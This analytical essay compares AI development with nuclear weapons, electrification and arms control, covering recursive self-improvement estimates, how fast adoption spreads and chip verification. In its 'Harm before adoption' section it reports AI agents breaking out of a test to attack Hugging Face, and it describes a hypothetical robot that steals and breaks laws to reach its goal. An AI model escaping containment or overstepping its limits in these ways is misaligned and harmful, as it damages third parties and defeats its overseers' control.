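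Some of the ten events came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but it could not go far. Aeroplanes improved over the next sixteen years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

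AI might change a job abruptly in this way. A system that makes slightly fewer mistakes each year may be of limited use while someone has to check all its work, then replace the whole team once checking is no longer needed. This seems a more plausible route to sudden change than a jump like the one from TNT to uranium. It is also easier to prepare for, because gradual improvement can be tracked, and anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the 1919 transatlantic record.

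### What happens at critical mass

The speed of a nuclear chain reaction depends on the *multiplication factor*, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a lump of uranium starts with N₀ fissions, the number in the nth generation afterwards is:

N = N₀ × kⁿ

Suppose there are 1,000 fissions to begin with:

| k | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
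| 0.9 | 122 | Almost certainly none |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 6,727 | About 13.8 million |

Adding uranium raises k because a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Someone assembling the lump would see very little happen until k passed 1, and then the reaction would grow on its own.

How quickly a chain reaction grows also depends on how long each generation lasts. In a bomb, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. In Fermi's reactor of 1942, k was only about 1.0006 and some of the neutrons emerged seconds late, so the power doubled about every two minutes. The operators had plenty of time to shut it down.

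The comparison with recursive self-improvement pairs the parts like this:

- Fission: an improvement to an AI system
- Neutrons: the extra research that the improved system makes possible
- k: the size of the next improvement relative to the one that led to it
- Generation: the time it takes to turn research into a better system

If k is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, even if human researchers contribute nothing more. If k is below 1, the loop can't sustain itself, but it still makes every improvement by people 1/(1 − k) times as large. With a k of 0.5, AI would double the pace of research but still depend on people to keep it going.

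### Grace's argument

Yudkowsky and others have used nuclear weapons as an analogy for rapid progress in AI. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this analogy concerns critical mass, not the leap in explosive power from TNT to the bomb. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, but chemical ones. The leap happened because nuclei store far more energy than chemical bonds, and no energy source in nature falls between the two. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of this gap in AI.

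She also considers whether critical mass could have caused the jump indirectly, by preventing anyone from first making small, weak nuclear weapons that would have filled the gap between TNT and the Nagasaki bomb. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first test. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Critical mass can therefore explain only a tiny part of the jump.

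Grace concludes that the history of nuclear weapons does not make an abrupt arrival of AI much more likely. This seems right about the jump in explosive power, and Bartha's test gives the same result. The energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions explains that jump, and AI has no known gap of that kind. The critical mass analogy shows only what would happen if AI research had a k above 1, and finding out whether it does requires measuring AI research itself.

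### Christiano on abruptness

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures abruptness in years instead of explosive power. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he estimates that the bomb took about four years to build and about four more to substantially overtake conventional explosives, when the economy took about twenty years to double. He also measures cost differently from AI Impacts. He thinks the wartime bombs killed people about as cheaply as firebombing did, even including the cost of the Manhattan Project, and that nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper by 1950.

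Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have given a country a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to impose its will on its rivals, but that a two-year lead would not. He invites corrections. One reader says that four years of progress in fighter aircraft or tanks would also have decided the war. Others doubt that the United States could have defeated the Soviet Union with its early arsenal. The United States had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948, and the new jet fighters could shoot down its slow bombers.

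The dispute about the arsenal matters for AI because software is much easier to copy than bombs are to make. This difference seems to count against only part of the analogy, though one reader concludes from it that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI. Within days, a company with a much better model could run as many copies as its chips allowed, so a lead of months might be worth more than the four-year American lead in nuclear weapons was. But some of what the copies could do would still require factories and laboratories, which take longer to build.

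Christiano considers the case for a nuclear discontinuity much stronger than for any other technology. He cites the energy gap and the unusual importance in war of how much energy a weapon carries for its weight. Nuclear power stations used the same physics and do not seem to have caused a similar jump. He also notes that making a nuclear weapon weaker does not make it much cheaper, so there was no market for weak early versions. Weak AI systems, by contrast, are cheap and sell well, so the world gets some experience with them before stronger ones arrive.

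### Does AI research sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that an explosion would not necessarily follow. Each discovery may make the next one harder to find, so progress could slow down even if AI did all the research.

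Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous progress. They prefer to ask whether AI research has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up although the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. In their main calculation, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The product works like k, since it measures how much of an improvement comes back after one trip round the loop:

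- Return to research: about 1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
- Effect of efficiency on capability: about 6.5. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
- Effect of capability on research: unknown. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15%.

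Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the unknown quantity, k, from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points on the index since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a k of about 0.6. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, which would make k lower. But they also think each extra point helps research more than the last, so this average may understate the current value.

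They warn that the loop could cross the threshold and then stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI learns to make one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and further progress on that stage can save at most another half hour. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that people's ability to review it has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

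A shortage of chips for experiments or of good training data could have the same effect. Acceleration might also be confined to fields such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR does not consider the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The companies' claims and METR's investigation

AI companies say they are approaching automated research but have not reached it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without help, and stated, "We are not there yet." In September the company published an index of research automation, which used ratings by its own models. By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company found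 no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. A system that needs this much help could speed up research considerably, but it is far from being able to keep the loop going alone.

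METR has since found faster progress than Anthropic had reported, in an 11-week investigation of the company published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), was that AI had caused about 80% of it. On that estimate, the pace without AI's contribution would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier one.

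This is good evidence that the loop exists, but a doubled pace requires a k of only about 0.5. If k were above 1, the pace would keep rising even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, but Anthropic is still adding both. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı* reports that, according to METR, AI does not yet make a large autonomous contribution to the critical stages of training. METR expects such contributions to grow soon, though, and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

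Employees' estimates are more dramatic. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If research effort really doubled, the economists' formula would put the loop above the threshold unless the newer model scored at least four or five points higher. But the company as a whole progressed less than twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Either the employees exaggerate, or most of their added productivity does not lead to better models.

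Outsiders can't easily check METR's attribution to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. She also gives METR's wider range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic has promised to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached this point, and METR's range is too wide to settle whether it has now.

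*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Public evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Physicists could watch k approach 1 by counting neutrons as they added uranium, but AI researchers have no similarly good way to measure how close an intelligence explosion is.

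They do have more time between generations. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. If k were 1.1 and each of those models counted as a generation, the twenty generations in the earlier table would take more than two years. Two years might be very short for legislators, but it is long enough for a company to notice the acceleration and stop. This estimate would be too long if AI found ways to improve itself without a new training run.

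### Castle Bravo

An estimate of k also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons because they had misjudged lithium-7, but the actual yield was 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) notes that the extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

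Slow neutrons have little effect on lithium-7, but the fast neutrons inside the bomb split it into helium, tritium and a free neutron. The lithium-7 therefore added both neutrons and fusion fuel, in the form of tritium, to the reaction.

AI developers could make the same kind of mistake with a component they think they understand. A model that contributes little to research when one person supervises it might contribute much more when thousands of copies share their results, or when a later model directs them. Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times its designers' estimate. A smaller error would matter for AI: if the economists' estimate of 0.6 for k is too low by a factor of 1.7, AI research can already sustain its own acceleration.

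## Electricity and other general-purpose technologies: how fast would the effects spread?

Even very fast AI research changes little outside the laboratory until people use its results. Those who compare AI with electricity, steam power or the computer expect adoption to take decades, as it did for those technologies. Most of them think AI will transform the economy, but slowly enough for firms, workers and legislators to adjust.

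The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

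Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it. One of his cases is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in much of the underlying science, but American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried new machine methods from one industry to another. If Ding is right, how fast AI spreads through a country depends partly on education and policy, and neglecting them can delay it by years.

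### Why electric factories took forty years

In the 1980s computers improved quickly while measured productivity grew disappointingly slowly, which puzzled economists. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that electricity had followed the same pattern. He compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations opened in New York and London soon afterwards. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

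Factories changed in roughly this order:

1. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed.
2. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The factory worked much as before and gained very little.
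3. Later owners gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called *unit drive*. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could place the machines in the order in which materials passed through them. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* calls this the real breakthrough.
4. Managers and workers then had to learn how to run such a factory. Workers had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently.

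Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that electricity helped factories less by making power cheaper than by letting them produce more with the same labour and equipment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the jump in US manufacturing productivity growth after the First World War to these new electrified factories.

David's main explanation for the delay is that tearing down a working steam-powered factory was unprofitable. Suppose factories last forty years and owners switch to unit drive only when they build a new one. Then 2.5% of factories switch each year, and converting half of them takes twenty years, even if every owner knows from the start that the new design is better.

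By Bartha's test, this part of the mechanism applies poorly to AI. An insurance company has no line shafts to replace and can switch software subscriptions within a month. If old buildings caused most of the delay in electrification, the dynamo gives little reason to expect AI to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on factory owners' need to learn by experiment, industry by industry, how to organize production around electricity. Firms that use AI face a similar task, and much of what an organization knows exists only in its employees' heads, so AI models have no access to it.

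The computer helps to separate the two causes, because offices did not have to wait for their buildings to wear out before adopting it. US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, which suggests that learning and reorganizing can take a long time by themselves. But early computers were weak and expensive, whereas a new AI model reaches people through devices they already own. AI therefore seems likely to spread faster than electricity or the computer did, though we can't infer from this history how much faster.

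### Where the delay should appear

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the products built on them and from the use people make of those products. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the last part in two, which gives four stages. His examples of the first two are language models and AI code editors. The other entries here follow the same pattern:

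| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in a software company | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Dynamo and electric motor | Large language model | Limited computing power; too many researchers following the same ideas |
| Product | Motors fit for factory use | Code editor with a model built in | Making the product reliable |
| Adoption | Owner replaces the steam engine | Programmer uses the editor every day | Learning when it helps and when it fails |
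| Reorganization | Owner rebuilds around separate motors | Company changes how it plans, checks and releases software | Management, law and agreement between organizations |

The view expects some delay at every stage, but its argument about the economy depends on the last three. Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. They therefore stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that whether a model is disappointing or impressive is not evidence for or against their view.

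The product stage is slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, became superhuman at chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not safely learn by trial and error on public roads. Exam scores are a poor measure of this kind of difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly did as well on the American bar exam as the top 10% of candidates, but the exam tests legal knowledge much more than the work lawyers do for clients.

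Reorganization is harder to predict because it may need many organizations to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. Better technology already exists, so inventing more would not remove the obstacle.

### Users, firms and profits in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the slower growth of companies such as Netflix and Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object that Netflix launched with a small catalogue and required a subscription, while Spotify began by invitation only. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million. More generally, they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people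 take much longer to change how they work.

The personal computer is a harder comparison for the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread slowly. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC reached only 20% within three. The paper argues that PCs were expensive and that these figures ignore how many hours people spend using each technology. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not show that AI is spreading slowly.

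One of their own examples may even count against them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing a suitable model automatically. The obstacle was largely a menu that most people ignored, and one product update removed it. Some other delays that seem to come from slow-changing habits may be as easy to fix.

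The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census question. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50% in a little under five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5% to half of factory power. The two measures are not equivalent, because a firm counts as using AI even if only a few employees do, while the figure for motors is their share of the power used.

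The results in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* look closer to the dynamo story. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this if firms were adding AI without reorganizing their work, much as factories first installed electric motors but kept the old drive shafts. However, the profit question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would give the same answer in both years.

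Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Writing code was evidently only one of the steps that limited how much software reached the public. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade somebody to use it. A 30% rise in releases is nevertheless large for a technology this new. The typical gap between coding activity and releases is also probably smaller than these figures suggest, because 180% was the top of a range.

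Revenue fits the view least well. According to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Revenue partly reflects how intensively customers use a product, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor say adoption figures should measure. But spending can grow faster than benefits because firms also pay for experiments that fail, and a few heavy users, such as software companies, may account for much of the spending.

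So far, AI has spread faster than electricity did, but its benefits have lagged behind its use, roughly as David described. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson noted that US economic growth had been about average and unemployment was below 5%, which he took as consistent with a normal technology. It is, but four years of data are too few to tell whether the delay will be eight years or thirty. If the delay is short, the share of large firms reporting higher profits should soon start to rise.

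Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades rather than months or years (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Persuasion, 2026). *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

### A technology that could reorganize the factory

In the 1920s, people had to do all the work of redesigning factories around electricity. AI agents might do some of the equivalent work themselves, by rewriting a company's software, drafting new procedures and training the staff. They might also do the research that produces better agents. If so, the delays in adopting electricity are a weaker guide to how fast AI's effects would spread.

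Kapoor and Narayanan have accepted part of the premise in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they also described growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

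Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about research. Their August 2026 essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which *At a glance* lists among their most important, draws on two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. In these, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and the title's "yet" allows that agents may do such research later.

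Their main answer, which doesn't depend on what agents can do today, is that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. An agent could plan a hospital's new workflow in an afternoon, but the hospital would still need its regulator's permission and evidence from real patients. They concede in a footnote to the guide that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

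This answer is strong for hospitals and weaker for businesses that face few rules. A new company can build itself around AI from the start instead of reorganizing, much as the owner of a new factory could install separate motors without scrapping any shafts. If such companies undercut older ones, an industry could change within a few years while most of its established firms were still adapting.

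Some critics accept that the economy may change slowly but still reject the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but argues that effects which arrive gradually at first do not make AI continuous with past technologies. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, points out that when machines replaced muscle, people could move to mental work, and asks what they would do if machines took over that too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to specify and supervise what AI does. The dynamo offers little evidence either way, because it was never an alternative to human supervisors.

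### Harm before adoption

Slow adoption protects jobs better than it protects computers from attack. A bank may need years to rebuild its procedures around a new model, but a criminal can use the model the day it comes out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, with no customer involved (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). This contradicts the guide's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not while they develop it.

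Narayanan and Kapoor had separated the two issues before the attack. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) says that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. Its case for calm about misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained from these tools because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years went badly, when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

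For systems that misbehave without a human attacker, the 2025 essay argues instead that organizations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This describes well how a careful business buys software, but such testing gives less protection when a system can do serious damage during the test, as OpenAI's agents did.

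Defences against misuse help only once hospitals, schools and small government agencies adopt them, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that organizations adopt new technology slowly. They acknowledge that such bodies are badly defended now. They also say that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so trying to stop a dangerous ability from spreading may delay it by only a few months. If the defences take years to install, as the dynamo would suggest, there is a strong case for starting before anyone has demonstrated the danger.

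### Resilience and ordinary rules

The preparation Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is mostly *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They object to drastic restrictions on who may build powerful AI, partly because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Their 2025 essay sorts the measures they favour into four groups:

- general strengthening of society, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets
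- groundwork for good policy, such as technical expertise in government and openness from AI developers
- measures useful whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as the release of open models

They also want ordinary regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, as aviation authorities already do. They expect some rules to speed adoption. In 2000 the United States made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions, and the use of small drones grew rapidly after clear rules for them came in 2016. They recommend training and stronger social safety nets for workers. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their objection to drastic measures leaves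 room for laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes.

People who expect faster change support much of this too, including transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the US government had yet to take concrete action on any of these. They were preparing a joint statement in September 2025 with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years. They thought common ground on policy mattered more than agreement about the future.

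The conflict is over the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. Governments can reverse a subsidy or a competition rule, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Someone who thinks faster change is even moderately likely can therefore fully support the first three groups and still want to decide about each powerful open model separately.

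## Nuclear deterrence and arms control as models for AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI partly because it has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Other researchers think advanced computer chips come close to being one. If they are right, governments might be able to adapt some of the tools they developed for managing the risks of nuclear weapons, such as inspections, treaties and deterrence.

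Hatz reviews work on the nuclear analogy for AI and finds that writers use nuclear history as a source of policies to copy, concepts such as deterrence, and warnings about what failed. They also use it to make bold ideas respectable, since statesmen once seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international ownership.

Borrowing a concept from nuclear policy requires less similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than copying an institution does. A copied institution will probably fail unless the conditions that made the original work are also present.

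### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group advising the US government, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued roughly as follows:

1. The same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, so a country that runs them can switch to weapons quickly.
2. Inspectors visiting national plants would have to guess what the owners intended.
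3. If only an international authority may own uranium mines and run dangerous plants, inspectors no longer have to guess, because any such plant in national hands breaks the rules.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and Soviet–American cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. Williams (2005) recounts that on 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

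Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the American offer as "a pinky promise" in exchange for intrusive inspections. The two sides negotiated until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

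Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about later technologies. According to Hatz, they attribute the loss of support to Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Hatz also reviews Boudreaux and colleagues, who stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, puts more weight on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty.

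The reason the Baruch Plan failed matters for anyone designing an AI treaty. If the obstacle was sovereignty, any intrusive plan is likely to fail, but if it was unfairness, a plan that required the same sacrifice from both sides would have a better chance. The history doesn't show which explanation is right, because the plan was both intrusive and lopsided.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, revive the idea of international control for AI. The 1946 reasoning for international control of atomic energy applies quite well here. If only an international laboratory were allowed to train models above a certain size, inspectors who found another training run that large would not have to work out what it was for.

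The politics of early nuclear arms control are a poor model for AI. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, though on its own terms. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States would keep its lead over China, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. It is hard to tell how much China would accept in practice, since American opposition means that nobody will soon ask it to open its laboratories. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, in a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that radical schemes can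 attract broad support that is "tenuous and cynical".

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is far weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. It mostly inspects plants that countries own and run themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

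Much of an inspector's work resembles an auditor's. For each plant and period, the agency calculates:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency try to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a bomb. This works only for material the agency knows about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. Many countries later agreed to give inspectors wider access.

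In 2023 Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar agency for superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 for some of the functions such an agency would have. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he called for common standards for testing models, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons.

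The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules and international cooperation. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so Amodei's proposals are more likely to advance through agreements between particular countries than through a new UN agency.

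Critics of the nuclear model would object even if the politics were easier. Hatz collects their main reasons:

- AI is a general technology with countless ordinary uses, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms.
- Private companies build the leading AI systems, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.
- Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.
- Inspectors can measure uranium, but software leaves much less to see and changes faster than institutions can respond.

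AI's generality is a strong objection to controlling all of it, but a weaker one to controlling only the largest training runs. Nuclear rules make a similar distinction between highly enriched uranium and the radioactive isotopes used in hospitals. Private ownership is probably manageable too, because governments already license privately owned reactors. The objections about copying and inspection are more serious. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the theft would not show up in an inventory as missing uranium would.

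### Counting chips

Chips are the part of AI most like uranium. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, argues that inspectors could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level they have handled before. Inspectors would have to concentrate on hardware, and governments would have to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

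The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would work rather well for chips. If a company starts the year with 100,000 advanced chips, buys 20,000, scraps 5,000 and can show inspectors 112,000 at the end, 3,000 are missing. Inspectors can count chips exactly, whereas measurements of uranium in a large plant always contain some error.

A rough calculation shows how much 3,000 missing chips could do. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice:

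- Total work: 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days
- With 30,000 chips: about 96 days
- With 3,000 chips: about 965 days

An inspector who could detect the loss of 3,000 chips would therefore have more than two years to find them, which supports Baker's side of the argument. But the economists who estimated whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration report that the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the same 3,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 320 days with next year's methods and about 107 days with those of the year after. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum amount of computing power for AI. An AI agency would have to keep tightening its rules, and might eventually have to regulate quantities of computing power that ordinary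 businesses own.

Counting chips also can't establish more than where they are, because a data centre can use the same equipment to train a new model or answer customers' questions. Hickey concludes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 that verification will be easier if engineers make permitted and forbidden systems easy to tell apart. For AI, this might mean chips or data centres that keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs, though inspectors would need to read it without learning the company's secrets.

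Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. The release of a trained model's weights also has no direct nuclear counterpart, and inspecting data centres cannot undo it.

The superpowers worked together through the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, whereas the United States restricts chips to stay ahead of its main rival, China. The United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said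 it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese firms had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply, and guessed that China was many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

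These controls may slow China down, but they probably make a shared inspection system harder to negotiate. China would have to let foreigners count its chips while the United States tried to limit how many it had. Boudreaux and colleagues warn, based on the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead. If China learns to make advanced chips in quantity, the United States will lose much of its power to enforce limits alone and will need China's cooperation more.

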